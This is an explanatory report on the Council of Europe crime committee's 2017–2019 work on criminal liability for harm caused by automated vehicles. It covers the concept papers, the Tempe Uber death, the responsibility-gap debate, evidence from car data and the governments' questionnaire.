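# The Council of Europe's first work on criminal liability for automated vehicles and AI

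## Why the committee began with automated vehicles, 2017 to October 2018

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union and larger, with 47 member states in 2018, including Russia, Turkey and Switzerland. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, but it also prepares common legal standards in many other fields. The European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC), which dates from 1958 according to the Council of Europe's *AI and Criminal Law* (2020), does this work in criminal law. In 2017 the committee began to consider who should be criminally liable when a machine driven by artificial intelligence injures or kills someone. It used self-driving cars as its test case, and by October 2018 it had two versions of a plan for an international legal text on the subject.

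### The committee and its instruments

The CDPC is made up of senior officials whom governments choose because they are responsible for criminal policy at home. Each member state has one vote. In this period the full committee met twice a year, and a nine-member Bureau steered its work between meetings. The CDPC is subordinate to the Committee of Ministers, where governments make decisions on behalf of the Council of Europe.

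The CDPC may prepare conventions, recommendations and reports, according to a later Council of Europe study of AI (2020). A convention is a treaty that can oblige states to make certain conduct a crime, or to help each other with evidence and extradition. It binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can be slow. The MEDICRIME Convention, a treaty against counterfeit medicines that opened for signature in 2011, had 11 parties by September 2017, according to the Council of Europe's *List of decisions* (2017). A recommendation is non-binding advice to all the member states. It is quicker to produce because it needs no ratification, but it is also easier to ignore. The Council of Europe calls both "instruments", and neither version of the plan specified which kind was intended.

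### How the work started

The Committee of Ministers told the European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC) to consider the criminal-law challenges of robotics and AI. The instruction appears in the CDPC's terms of reference for 2018 and 2019, the Council of Europe's *European Committee on Crime Problems (CDPC)*, which name self-driving cars, drones and other robots that can cause physical harm independently of a human operator. The CDPC responded at its plenary session of 28 November to 1 December 2017 by telling its secretariat to send governments a "very short questionnaire" on the state of their legislation, according to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2017).

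The work began more than three months before the fatal Arizona crash that is central to the concept papers. The Bureau happened to meet in Venice two days after that crash. It proposed that each plenary concentrate on two or three subjects, such as AI, prison overcrowding and joint investigation teams. The Council of Europe's *List of decisions* (2018) from the meeting does not mention Arizona. A good deal of it concerns money. The Bureau feared budget cuts, and defended the CDPC as the only body on the continent that handled extradition, legal assistance and prisons for all 47 states. A new subject with an obvious cross-border side would have been attractive in that position, though nobody recorded this as a reason.

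In June 2018 Jan Kleijssen, the director responsible for this area, urged the committee to discuss criminal responsibility for machines such as autonomous vehicles. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2018), the plenary set aside 28 November for a session with experts. The first concept paper followed on 14 September.

Automated cars had practical advantages as a test case. They cross borders, so an accident can involve a driver, a manufacturer and a victim from three countries. They also seemed likely to arrive soon. Both papers relied on a forecast by the market research firm IHS Markit of up to 600,000 vehicles with some autonomy in 2025 and 21 million a year in 2035. Finally, the car industry already had a scale for grading automation. The Council of Europe's *Questionnaire Concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2019) later pointed out that such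 a scale makes it easier to compare different countries' laws.

### Negligence, and what changes at level 3

Criminals can hack a car and use it as a weapon, and both concept papers mention the possibility. But most harm from automated driving will be accidental, so the offence that matters most is negligence. Its definition varies from country to country. Usually a prosecutor has to show that

- the defendant had a duty of care, meaning an obligation to act as a careful person in that position would;
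- the defendant breached it, and the breach caused the harm;
- the harm was foreseeable;
- the harm was avoidable, in that proper care would have prevented it.

Some legal systems punish any breach of the duty, and others only a gross one. Recklessness is more serious than ordinary negligence because a reckless person sees the risk and takes it anyway. The Council of Europe later asked governments what their law required, listing gross breach, simple breach, foreseeability, preventability and recklessness as separate boxes to tick.

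If a driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist, every element of the offence is easy to establish. If software was steering and mistook the cyclist for a shadow, there may be nobody to hold responsible. The engineers knew that their software would make mistakes, but perhaps not this one, and perhaps no reasonable amount of testing would have revealed it. The concept papers call this absence of a responsible person a "responsibility gap".

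Civil liability exists to compensate the victim, who brings the claim, and an insurer or a company can pay. In many European countries, the keeper of a car must pay for the damage it does even without proof of fault. Criminal liability exists to punish. The state brings the case, has to meet a higher standard of proof, and may generally punish people only for their own fault. Prosecutors may therefore not know whom to charge, even in a country whose civil system promptly pays every victim of an automated car. Lawyers call criminal law the last resort (*ultima ratio*), so the CDPC limited its project to cases in which the harm or the breach of duty was serious enough for punishment.

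How much care the law can demand of a driver depends on what the car is doing. The industry's scale comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body:

- Level 0: the human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings from the car.
- Level 1: the system helps with either steering or speed.
- Level 2: the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human must watch the road throughout and correct it.
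- Level 3: the system drives under certain conditions and the human may stop watching, but must take over when the system issues a take-over request.
- Level 4: the system drives under certain conditions and can bring the car to safety by itself if nobody responds.
- Level 5: the system can drive anywhere that a human could.

The step from level 2 to level 3 is the one that matters for negligence. A level 2 driver who watches a film has breached the duty of care, and if someone dies, the case looks much like that of the texting driver. At level 3, if national law accepts the system's design, the driver is allowed to watch the film and has only a narrower duty to stay fit to resume control and to resume it in time. If the car kills someone without having asked the driver to take over, the driver, who is the usual defendant, may have done nothing wrong.

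The concept papers' labels for the automation levels can mislead readers because they differ from SAE's. The papers use "highly automated" for level 3 and "fully automated" for level 4, while SAE uses "conditional" for level 3 and "high" for level 4.

### The accidents, and the death in Tempe

Both papers open with "incidents", but describe almost none of them. The Council of Europe (2018) put most of the cases in footnotes to the September paper: a Munich judgment of 2007, a Tesla accident in Norway, a Swiss Tesla driver who wanted a milder sentence, and a collision involving a self-driving Swiss post bus. Another footnote reports that the Dutch vehicle authority asked its American counterpart about a fatal Tesla crash, because the Dutch authority had approved the Autopilot function for Europe. This is thin evidence for a new legal problem. The Munich file number indicates a civil case,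 and Tesla's Autopilot was a level 2 system, which required the driver to keep watching. Except for the bus, the paper describes all its European examples as accidents with "assisted driving".

The papers describe one case in the main text, in which an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by an automated vehicle. The papers date the crash to 19 March 2018, but it happened in Tempe on the evening of Sunday 18 March. The error probably comes from the *New York Times* article cited in their footnote, which is dated 19 March.

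The victim was Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and so failed to predict her path. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The board concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing where she did, and Arizona's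 lax oversight of testing.

The Council of Europe had asked in September 2018 whether responsibility lay with the manufacturer, the authority that permitted the tests or the operator in the car. The safety board found failings by the developer, the state and the operator, but only the operator faced criminal charges. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in the neighbouring county. In March 2019 she decided that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but did not explain her reasoning. A grand jury indicted Vasquez, the operator, for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled the civil claims of Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

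The case is a weak example of harm without a culprit, because a human was present with a clear duty to watch, and the court convicted her. It is a better example of how liability can fall on the person nearest to the machine while the company that designed both the machine and the job of watching it goes unpunished. Whether that is unjust depends on evidence about Uber's decisions that no criminal court examined.

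### The plan

The project was to cover harm from civilian uses of autonomous technology, but not military ones. In September, the Council of Europe set it four objectives: to establish what national and international law already provided, to determine which conduct states should criminalise when people delegate tasks to machines, to work out where existing principles could attribute the harm to a person or a company, and to examine what an international instrument might contain.

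Four outputs were to follow within two years:

1. a questionnaire to governments, with an expert analysis of the replies;
2. an international conference, which would draw conclusions on the need for an instrument;
3. a drafting group to write it;
4. a second conference to launch it.

The headline budget was about €765,000, which the September paper itemises to €763,552. It allotted €273,600 to two staff posts, €220,000 to the two conferences, €200,000 to four drafting meetings and €10,000 to the research meant to establish whether the law had a gap. The launch conference alone was to cost eleven times as much as that research, although nobody had yet shown that a new text was necessary. Surveys cost less than conferences, so the ratio is weak evidence on its own, but the budget fits the September paper's wording, which treats the need for new rules as settled.

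### What changed in October

The second version is dated 16 October 2018. The Council of Europe's *List of decisions* (2018) shows that the title had changed by the start of that month, when the Bureau, meeting in Vienna, took note of a project on "Automated Vehicles". The Council of Europe (2018) left most of the text unchanged and mainly revised the most confidently worded passages of the first version.

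| Subject | 14 September | 16 October |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicles | "autonomous" | "automated" |
| What states should do | they "must provide a specific legal framework" | they "thoughtfully need to consider" how to deal with the technology |
| A responsibility gap | there "will be" one | there "could be" one |
| Rules made in advance | "indispensable" | possibly "valuable" |
| A special legal regime | the gap "may necessitate" one | no mention |
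| Whose liability | "individual" | that of natural and legal persons |
| The car in Arizona | "there was no driver" | there was a safety driver |
| Who is responsible for such a crash | no clear answer | no clear answer "for many people"; easier to tell, according to others |
| Task of the first conference | conclusions on the need for an instrument | conclusions on the need, "or not" |

The largest concession was to treat the gap in criminal liability as a hypothesis in October, when it had been a premise in September. The project's stated aim changed from ensuring that someone would always have to answer for serious harm to "assess[ing] the need" for consistent rules. This was a better basis for a survey, because a reply that existing law is good enough would now count as a result. Dropping the special regime, which the first paper had called *sui generis* (of its own kind), also allowed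 for the possibility that ordinary criminal law might be enough.

"Automated" describes a task that someone has given to a machine, while "autonomous" suggests a machine that governs itself, which makes the humans behind it easier to overlook. SAE's standard advises against "autonomous" for a similar reason. The Council of Europe replaced the word inconsistently, however, and still referred to a machine's "autonomous decision-making processes" elsewhere in the text.

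According to the new remark about who is responsible, others find it "even easier" to identify the responsible party because more data is available. The Tempe crash partly supports this. Investigators could use the car's records to reconstruct what its software had detected at each fraction of a second, in more detail than any human driver could have remembered. But the records could not settle whether Uber's choices amounted to a crime, because good data helps much less with deciding how careful a developer has to be than with establishing causation.

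The edit on liability fixed an inconsistency in the September paper, which had limited its aim to individuals although its third objective already included legal persons (companies and other organisations). A project confined to individuals would have left out companies, which have the most control over how an automated car behaves. Including them created a difficulty, since states differ on whether and how a company can commit a crime.

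Some edits gave national governments more room. The "expert drafting group" became an ad hoc group of national experts. The October version also acknowledges that some jurisdictions require no permit for automated driving because they consider anything that is not illegal to be allowed without permission. It mentions the United Nations bodies that already worked on road traffic and vehicle rules.

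The October paper kept other commitments from the earlier version. It now described rules made in advance only as "valuable", but the sentence immediately before still calls it "necessary" to help establish a clear criminal-law framework. Both versions raise the questions of whether a vehicle might one day answer to the law itself as an "e-person", much as a corporation does, and which risks of testing and using such cars the law should permit. The October paper dropped the itemised budget but kept the total of €765,000. The first conference could now conclude that Europe needed no instrument, but the overall outcome of the project was still "to establish an international instrument", with a drafting group to write it and a second conference to celebrate its adoption.

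## The expert session of November 2018 and the problem of the missing driver

On 28 November 2018, six weeks after the October concept paper had downgraded the gap in criminal liability to a possibility, the CDPC devoted a day of its plenary in Strasbourg to the subject. Government delegates met fifteen invited speakers. The programme, the Council of Europe's *Thematic Session on Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law* (2018), divided the day into four parts: an introduction to AI and the project, the state of national law, criminal law "without a human actor", and evidence.

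Most of the speakers were lawyers or officials, according to the Council of Europe's published list of participants. The exceptions included Dominik Herrmann, a computer scientist from Bamberg, Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford's Digital Ethics Lab, and Jérôme Perrin, the scientific director of Renault and the only speaker from industry. The part on national law included speakers from the UK Law Commission, the French road safety administration and justice ministry, and the Norwegian transport ministry, as well as professors from Würzburg and Vienna. Nobody on the programme represented crash victims or defence lawyers, which is a pity, because much of the day was about whom to punish and how a defendant could respond to data from a machine.

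Sabine Gless, a professor of criminal law at the University of Basel, led the first and third parts and summed up the day as rapporteur. She had already worked out much of the reasoning for German and American law with Silverman and Weigend in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016). The Council of Europe's introduction to the third part repeats that article's abstract, in places word for word. The article gives the reasons for several claims that appear in the programme without argument.

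### The machine and the people behind it

Robots are the easiest candidates for criminal liability to rule out. The Council of Europe explained in the programme that they cannot think of themselves as morally responsible or understand punishment as retribution. Gless and colleagues broke this down into three conditions.

- A robot would have to *act*. On a demanding reading of German theory, this takes a will of one's own and self-chosen goals. On a thinner reading, any movement that no other agent has fully determined will do, and a self-driving car might qualify.
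- It would have to deserve *blame*. Germany's Federal Court of Justice tied blame in 1952 to the ability to choose right over wrong. A car can choose whether to stop at a junction, but it has no view on whether stopping is right.
- The *punishment* would have to mean something to it. The owner would end up paying any fine, and scrapping a car is no penalty to a thing that has no wish to survive.

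Many countries punish companies, which are not persons in this sense either, but a fine on a company affects shareholders and managers, who can respond to it. The authors accepted that later machines might meet all three conditions, so they limited their conclusion to the robots of 2016. Dafni Lima, a doctoral student from Thessaloniki who spoke in the third part, took up the same question in *Could AI Agents Be Held Criminally Liable?* (2018). Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, counts her among the sceptics.

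A person who knowingly uses a robot to hurt people is liable in the ordinary way, because even a sophisticated robot is a tool. Negligence is harder, because the makers of a machine that learns by itself cannot fully predict what it will do, although they can predict that it will sometimes do harm.

In a questionnaire prepared for governments in May 2019, the Council of Europe presented the problem as a choice between two "mutually-exclusive conclusions". The first was that nobody is responsible, because the machine acted "on its own". The second was that the producer is responsible for practically everything, because anyone who sells such a machine can foresee some harm. The producer would then face something close to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault.

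The wording is almost unchanged from the 2016 article, but the working group behind the questionnaire left out the sentence that opened the article's answer, "The first line of argument is unconvincing." Gless and colleagues compared the producer to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager cannot plead that tigers are unpredictable, because that is why the cage should stay shut. The questionnaire therefore presented the dilemma to governments as open, although the rapporteur had already partly resolved it in print. The group may simply have wanted to avoid steering the replies.

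The tiger analogy, however, would make liability too broad. If foreseeing some harm is enough to create a duty to keep the machine off the road, no amount of care will protect a producer from liability, and nobody will sell automated cars even if they would kill fewer people than human drivers do. Traffic accidents, most of them due to human error, killed 3,377 people in Germany in 2014. Gless and colleagues therefore looked for ways to limit liability.

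They considered treating the robot as an intervening agent that breaks the causal chain between the producer and the harm. For example, if a careless driver puts someone in hospital and that person dies when an arsonist burns the hospital down, the law may not attribute the death to the driver. They rejected this reasoning for robots, partly because a swerve that looks spontaneous may result from bad programming, and partly because nobody would then be held responsible for the death. They also asked whether a robot might count as one of life's normal risks, like a falling tree. They thought it did not in 2016, but might once self-driving cars were an everyday sight.

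They preferred to adjust the duty of care. Producers would have to use the best available knowledge and technology, test extensively, monitor how the system learns, follow customers' reports and react at once to any harm. If a producer did all this and the car still killed someone, the law would treat the death as a socially accepted risk. A producer that ignored the reports could be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide.

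The Council of Europe adopted the outline of this middle position in the programme, but more tentatively. The article had argued for limiting liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures against the risk, while the programme said that "one could argue" for this. The programme also added a prediction that the public would demand the "utmost care", which weighed against such a limit. It omitted the list of duties, so delegates who had not read the article could not have known what "reasonable measures" might be, although the scope of liability depends largely on that.

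Even the full version is hard to reconcile with the argument from total road deaths. If a new model occasionally malfunctions for unknown reasons and reprogramming does not fix it, the producer has to take it off the market, although the car might still be much safer than the average driver.

The middle position would also change the law more in some countries than in others. Under German law, as the article describes it, a legal sale can create a duty to monitor and recall the product, and breaching that duty can be a crime. In the United States, criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, and courts have repeatedly refused to make manufacturers update products after sale. A prosecutor there would often have to show more than a failure to take reasonable measures.

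The article dealt with fully driverless cars, whereas the CDPC, in its test case, was most immediately interested in level 3 cars. The central question for level 3 cars was when a human on board must take over. The article remarked at the end that this question was probably more urgent, and that traditional doctrine could settle it more easily.

### Whether there is a gap at all

The term "responsibility gap" comes from philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An ordinary machine's manual establishes who is in control by describing how the machine will behave. An operator who follows the manual therefore accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently.

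Machines that change their own rules while in use upset this arrangement, because neither party can know what they will do. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. He also imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop to save battery power and then injures a child. He thought it unrealistic for society to give up such machines, so it would have to deal with cases in which nobody had enough control to be responsible.

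Matthias half acknowledged a weakness in the argument when he noted in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He called this "a different point", but for criminal law it is close to the main one. Prosecutors in a negligence case need not show that anyone controlled the machine at the moment of the accident. They can look for carelessness months earlier, when somebody chose to sell it, skipped a test or ignored a complaint. Matthias also discussed moral and legal responsibility together for most purposes, so he gave little weight to the difference between civil and criminal liability.

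A stronger reply denies the gap altogether. It holds that a machine has no right to act freely, so people who send it out to pursue their own ends lend it their freedom and accept responsibility before it moves. A more modest reply is that only culpability may be missing. Even when no individual deserves blame, a company can still owe the public an explanation and have a duty to prevent the next accident. Both replies are attractive in ethics, but they do not help a criminal court much, because it has to convict a particular person or company of a particular failure.

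A court's decision depends heavily on how precisely the defendant must have been able to foresee the harm. Suppose that a car's software fails to recognise a man carrying a ladder. If the engineers must have been able to foresee this man with this ladder, they will nearly always go free. If they need only have known that something might go wrong, they will nearly always be liable, as would the maker of any machine, since every machine fails occasionally. It is more sensible to ask whether they could have foreseen that the system would misread people carrying large objects, and whether that risk was big enough to require more testing. Complex software makes this harder to answer, but it is still a question about evidence. In Tempe, the general category of harm, which involved a pedestrian crossing the road away from a marked crossing, was not unusual.

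Users are in a weaker position than engineers because they have no training in the technology and may have no realistic chance to prevent an accident once the car has made a mistake. Requiring them to supervise constantly would mean that someone could formally be held liable, but it would remove much of the benefit of automation and punish people for failing at a task that humans do badly. If their liability instead depended on what they actually knew about the system, they would have a reason to learn as little as possible. A test of what they *ought* to have known avoids this, provided that somebody has given them usable instructions.

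The number of parties involved is a further difficulty. One firm makes the sensors, another supplies the maps and a third trains the software, and each may have made a small error that would have been harmless alone. In *Working Paper II*, written for the first meeting of the CDPC's expert group, Gless (2019) suggested that regulation might define each supplier's sphere of risk or impose liability along the supply chain. Corporate liability is another possible answer. According to Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), Thomas Weigend, who co-wrote the 2016 article, has since examined whether to extend such liability to harm caused by AI devices.

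The case is weaker still because manufacturers normally "freeze" safety-relevant driving software before building it into a car, as Gless (2019) reported in November in *Assessment of the Answers to the Questionnaire on Artificial Intelligence*. The software still responds to sensor input but does not keep learning on public roads. This makes it much more like the ordinary machine in Matthias's account, which the maker can test before sale in the form customers will use. Only six months earlier, the Council of Europe had told governments that these machines all had the ability and need to learn from "experience" without human interference.

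Frozen software can still be hard to understand. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend retells the story of a drone that its trainers wanted to keep inside a circle. Whenever it flew out, they switched it off and carried it back in, so it learned to leave the circle whenever it came near the edge. A frozen version of that drone would keep leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Matthias's gap in terms of complexity and the loss of direct control, and this broader version of the gap remains when software is frozen. But a manufacturer can look for a fault that stays the same. The legal question then becomes whether it looked hard enough, a familiar question in negligence.

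In the same assessment, Gless nevertheless called the responsibility gap "inevitably emerging", because some laws partly release the driver from responsibility without making clear who takes it over. This is a better argument than the one based on self-learning cars, but it does not make the gap inevitable, since legislators who release the driver can make somebody else responsible in the same statute.

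### Evidence from the car

A clear rule on liability is useless if nobody can prove what happened. The Council of Europe noted in the programme that a car does not normally keep all the data from an automated journey, because the manufacturer or another company stores it elsewhere. The data may also explain little. Engineers use deep learning for driving because it copes with unfamiliar surroundings, and they accept that people cannot follow how it reaches its decisions. This is known as the "black box problem", a term unrelated to the crash recorders also called black boxes.

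The programme's warning that investigators might fail to establish the relevant facts is only partly convincing. In Tempe, the car's records did not settle whether Uber had been criminally careless, but a court could have used test reports and witnesses to find out what Uber's engineers and managers knew. The model's opacity matters more when a company argues that no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

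The difficulty of questioning machine evidence also matters when the defendant is the driver. In one of the Council of Europe's hypothetical cases, a car's drowsiness detector alerts the driver to take a break, but he feels awake and carries on, and someone dies in the accident that follows. The prosecution offers the alert as evidence. The defence cannot question the detector as it could a passenger who testified that the driver looked tired, whom it could ask how well she could see his face and whether she had been dozing herself.

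Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and paragraph 3(d) gives defendants the right to examine the witnesses against them. In her working paper, Gless proposed this right as "a starting point to press for access to the source code", the training data and the system's learning parameters. She thought that adversarial trials, in which the two sides test each other's evidence, already had useful tools for challenging machines, but that inquisitorial trials, in which the judge leads the inquiry, did not yet have them. This is awkward for a European project because the inquisitorial tradition is strong on the continent.

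Her proposal would require a court to extend the meaning of "witness" or to rely instead on the right to adequate facilities for preparing a defence. Source code would also be of limited use because, as Matthias pointed out, nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, and an examiner has to run test cases and observe the output. An expert for the driver would therefore need a working copy of the detector and some idea of how often it raises false alarms. Few defendants could afford this, and the manufacturer might well plead trade secrecy. Gless suggested that independent experts might have to audit such systems long before any trial, and raised the question of protecting whistle-blowers.

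Data is also harder to obtain when it is on a server abroad. Investigators who simply log in may infringe the other state's sovereignty, but formal mutual legal assistance takes time. The Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention already provides for orders to preserve data and to hand it over. Gless was unsure whether that was enough, because the company storing the data, often a private cloud provider, might now control access more effectively than any government. In the programme, the Council of Europe raised the case of a car that causes an accident in one country and drives on into another while still transmitting. It asked whether the police should request help from the state where the car is, the state where the data is, or both.

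A state may also refuse to help because of dual criminality, the rule that it assists only in prosecuting conduct that is also a crime under its own law. The EU has narrowed this rule, but according to Gless it generally applies among Council of Europe states. For example, a driver whose country allows reading while the car drives might read a book in a neighbouring country that forbids it. If the car kills someone, the prosecutor may ask for the data stored in the driver's home country. Negligent killing is a crime practically everywhere, so the request should succeed if the home authorities look only at the name of the offence. If they look at what made the driver negligent, they may find that their own law allows it. Gless added that there was no problem in theory, because each country's traffic law applies on its own roads, but she expected problems in practice. She reported no actual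 refusal, and with so few automated cars on the road there may not have been any.

The Council of Europe asked in the programme whether automated driving needed a common supranational approach. Its short notice published after the event, *A Thematic Session on artificial intelligence and criminal law responsibility* (2018), lists the question as *why* such an approach is needed.

### Gless's final remarks

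Gless (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on CDPC Work*, summed up the day in five numbered points. She said that legal instruments for dealing with AI were "in principle already available", though existing models of liability might prove inadequate and leave "specific gaps". Tort, contract, insurance and administrative law also had to be considered, she said. She suggested that civil and criminal law should consider whether the companies behind automated cars were trustworthy, since their transparency and truthfulness might reveal a safety problem earlier than the product's design would. This would direct attention to the company's conduct before a crash, where a prosecutor can find the most evidence.

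Her firmest statement was that if the law allows an automated driving system, a user who lawfully engages it "in principle" cannot be criminally responsible for offences that arise solely from the driving itself. Her examples were speeding, dangerous driving and manslaughter.

The rule does not protect a level 2 driver who looks away, or a level 3 driver who ignores a take-over request or switches the system on where it is not approved, because the offence then arises partly from the driver's own conduct. The rule was also a statement of principle about laws that most member states had not yet written, and a parliament could allow the technology and still hold the driver responsible.

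The remarks were also Gless's own, and the Council of Europe gave delegations until 24 December to comment on them. But before the plenary closed on 29 November, the CDPC took up her suggestion and decided to create a group of experts for "mapping the ground".

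## The 2019 working group and the survey of governments

The experts met for the first time in Paris on 27 March 2019 and had one day to prepare a questionnaire for governments. According to the Council of Europe's *Report* (2019), Austria, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Russia, Slovenia and Switzerland sent officials or academics. The experts elected Gless as chair. Three more legal scholars took part, including Eric Hilgendorf of Würzburg, but the German government, which already had a law on level 3 driving, sent nobody. Dominik Herrmann, the computer scientist who had spoken in November, sent apologies for his absence.

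Carlo Chiaromonte, the CDPC's secretary, told the group that the replies would inform a decision on future work, such as drafting a convention. In her working paper for the meeting, however, Gless had already scheduled the start of work on an instrument for early 2020 and a finished draft for that autumn. She suggested that it could be a protocol to an existing treaty, a new convention or a recommendation, but did not list the option of having no instrument.

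### Why the group kept to cars

The secretariat had brought a 14-question draft, the Council of Europe's *Draft Questionnaire Concerning Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2019). Its first question covered any interaction between robots and humans, such as in surgery and industrial work. Some delegations asked whether the survey should deal only with cars. The group expected to concentrate on levels 2 to 4 of driving automation, but other delegations wanted to look further ahead and include level 5.

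Gless replied that one reason to concentrate on automated driving was that current criminal law fell short there, but the survey was supposed to find out whether it did. A better reason raised at the meeting was that some states were wary of legal rules for areas without concrete cases, and there had already been automated driving cases that called for a response from criminal law. The group therefore kept to cars and agreed to start the questionnaire with a hypothetical accident. It left open the possibility of moving on to other fields, such as robots in health care.

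The group also improved the draft by removing a question that asked governments to choose why "prosecution is not possible" after an authorised self-driving car runs over a child. All three answers were reasons why the robot itself could not be liable, so a government that thought the manufacturer might be guilty had no suitable answer to choose. The final version also omits a useful question, which asked whether companies were generally liable under national law.

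### Airbags and accepted risk

There was "much debate" about socially accepted risk. Gless had argued in her working paper that the central question for automated driving might be how much risk each society would accept. Different answers could cause disputes over dual criminality, which a common definition would make less likely.

The draft had illustrated the idea with ordinary driving, which is legal even though it sometimes kills people without anyone being at fault. The group decided to add airbags as a further example. In the final questionnaire, the Council of Europe explained that an airbag set off by a pothole might kill a passenger, but that airbags save lives in many other situations.

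The airbag example is easier to understand, but it makes the idea look less controversial than it is. The people most at risk from an airbag are the people it protects, whereas pedestrians bear some of the risk of an automated car without having chosen to ride in it. Where the law requires airbags, a public authority has also weighed the deaths they cause against the lives they save. It is much less clear that society has accepted the risk if a car company's engineers decide privately how cautious their software should be.

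The question was also ambiguous. It described accepted risk as an option to "forgo criminal prosecution", which suggests that an offence took place and the prosecutor chose not to prosecute. In many legal systems, the doctrine means there was no offence. The difference matters for mutual legal assistance, because dual criminality depends on whether the conduct is a crime, not on whether a prosecutor would pursue it.

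### The questionnaire and who replied

The questionnaire went to member states in May 2019. It had 11 numbered questions, several with multiple parts. Many had boxes to tick because the secretariat had wanted "closed" questions that were easy to answer. The questions covered existing and planned legislation, negligence, strict liability, shared fault, accepted risk and evidence. The group had removed the questions on the Cybercrime Convention to avoid duplicating another committee's work.

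By 12 November, 36 of the 47 member states had replied. This was a good response compared with a CDPC survey on victims' rights the same year, which received 26 replies. The 11 states that had not replied included the United Kingdom and the Netherlands.

Gless and the working group summarised the replies in their assessment but gave hardly any numbers. They reported what "most", "some" or "a few" states did, although the tick-boxes would have made counting easy. "Most" could mean 19 states or 35, so the findings are good evidence of the range of national approaches but weaker evidence of how common each one was.

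### A death on the motorway

In the example case, a country has just allowed cars with an "autopilot system" on its motorways. The driver must be ready to take over within 20 seconds. In the first months, a local condition, such as morning mist or rubbish on the road, makes the cars brake unnecessarily, for instance when a plastic bag drifts in the wind. The producer and its suppliers do their best to fix this, but everyone involved knows the cars will need time to adjust.

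A car on autopilot then kills a pedestrian. Investigators find defective sensors and a severe software defect in the braking assistant, but cannot prove which caused the accident. In another version, they can prove that the sensors did not detect the victim, probably because the victim was holding a bag at arm's length and the engineers had "tuned out" images of bags to stop the false braking.

The 20 seconds are of little use here. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 700 metres in that time, and a system that has not detected a pedestrian has no trigger for a take-over request. The driver's liability therefore depends on what the law required before any such request.

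The working group published no model answer. The analysis below applies three countries' rules independently, and neither their governments nor any court has confirmed it.

Gless gave Austria as the example of a country where "all responsibility remains with the human driver". The Austrian Federal Ministry of Transport, Innovation and Technology's *Automated Driving Regulation* (2016), which the ministry amended in 2019, is narrower. It allows drivers to hand over certain tasks but keeps them responsible at all times for *resuming* them. The German wording in *AutomatFahrV* (2022), from RIS, Austria's official legal database, is the same on this point. A prosecutor could argue that this duty requires drivers to watch the road well enough to know when to step in. But a conviction for negligence would still require proof that an attentive driver would have seen the pedestrian and been able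 to stop. If the victim stepped out of the mist ten metres ahead, the charge should fail in Austria too.

Since 2017, Germany's Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver to look away, provided that he stays alert enough to take over. He must do so immediately if the system prompts him, or if obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist. In the example the system gave no prompt, so the driver has probably done nothing wrong unless the mist was so thick that the system was plainly unsuitable. Arzt and Ruth-Schumacher (2017), in *Überführen hoch- oder vollautomatisierter Fahrzeuge in den „risikominimalen Zustand“*, point out that the Act also requires the vehicle to meet the legal and international standards. A car with two serious defects might not meet them, but the driver could hardly have known that. In a later study, the Council of Europe noted that the Act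 did not specify how these rules affected the driver's criminal liability.

The French rules date from 22 May 2019, three days after the final questionnaire, and cover only tests on public roads, so they apply if the car is a test vehicle. The driver is not criminally liable while the system is running under the prescribed conditions and is informing him in real time that it can observe the traffic and carry out any manoeuvre. He becomes liable again once the system has issued a take-over request and the time for responding has run out, or if he ignores that the conditions are obviously not met. While the driver is not liable, the holder of the test permit pays any traffic fines. If someone is hurt, the permit holder is also criminally liable for unintentional injury or death, but only if a fault in the implementation of the system is established. In a criminal statute, "fault" more naturally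 means carelessness than a technical defect. The prosecutor would therefore have to show that the permit holder had, for example, put the car on the road without adequate tests.

### Why every charge may fail

If the driver is innocent, attention turns to the companies. Suppose that one of them made the sensors and another the braking software, and that both were careless. The death could have come about in three ways:

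| What caused the death | Sensor maker | Software maker |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor defect alone | responsible | not responsible |
| The software defect alone | not responsible | responsible |
| Both defects together | responsible | responsible |

A criminal court has to give each defendant the benefit of the doubt. The sensor maker can say that the software alone may have caused the death, and the software maker can say the same of the sensors. Since nobody can disprove either account, the court has to acquit both, although at least one of them certainly contributed to the death. This responsibility gap could arise without self-learning machines or unforeseeable behaviour, even with two badly made mechanical parts, but complex supply chains and software that is hard to inspect make it more likely.

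The problem would largely disappear if a single company were responsible for the whole system, because it would no longer matter which part had failed. In France, the permit holder has nearly this role. The prosecutor would still have to prove carelessness, and if the company had been careful about the sensors but not about the software, the uncertainty about which part had failed would matter again.

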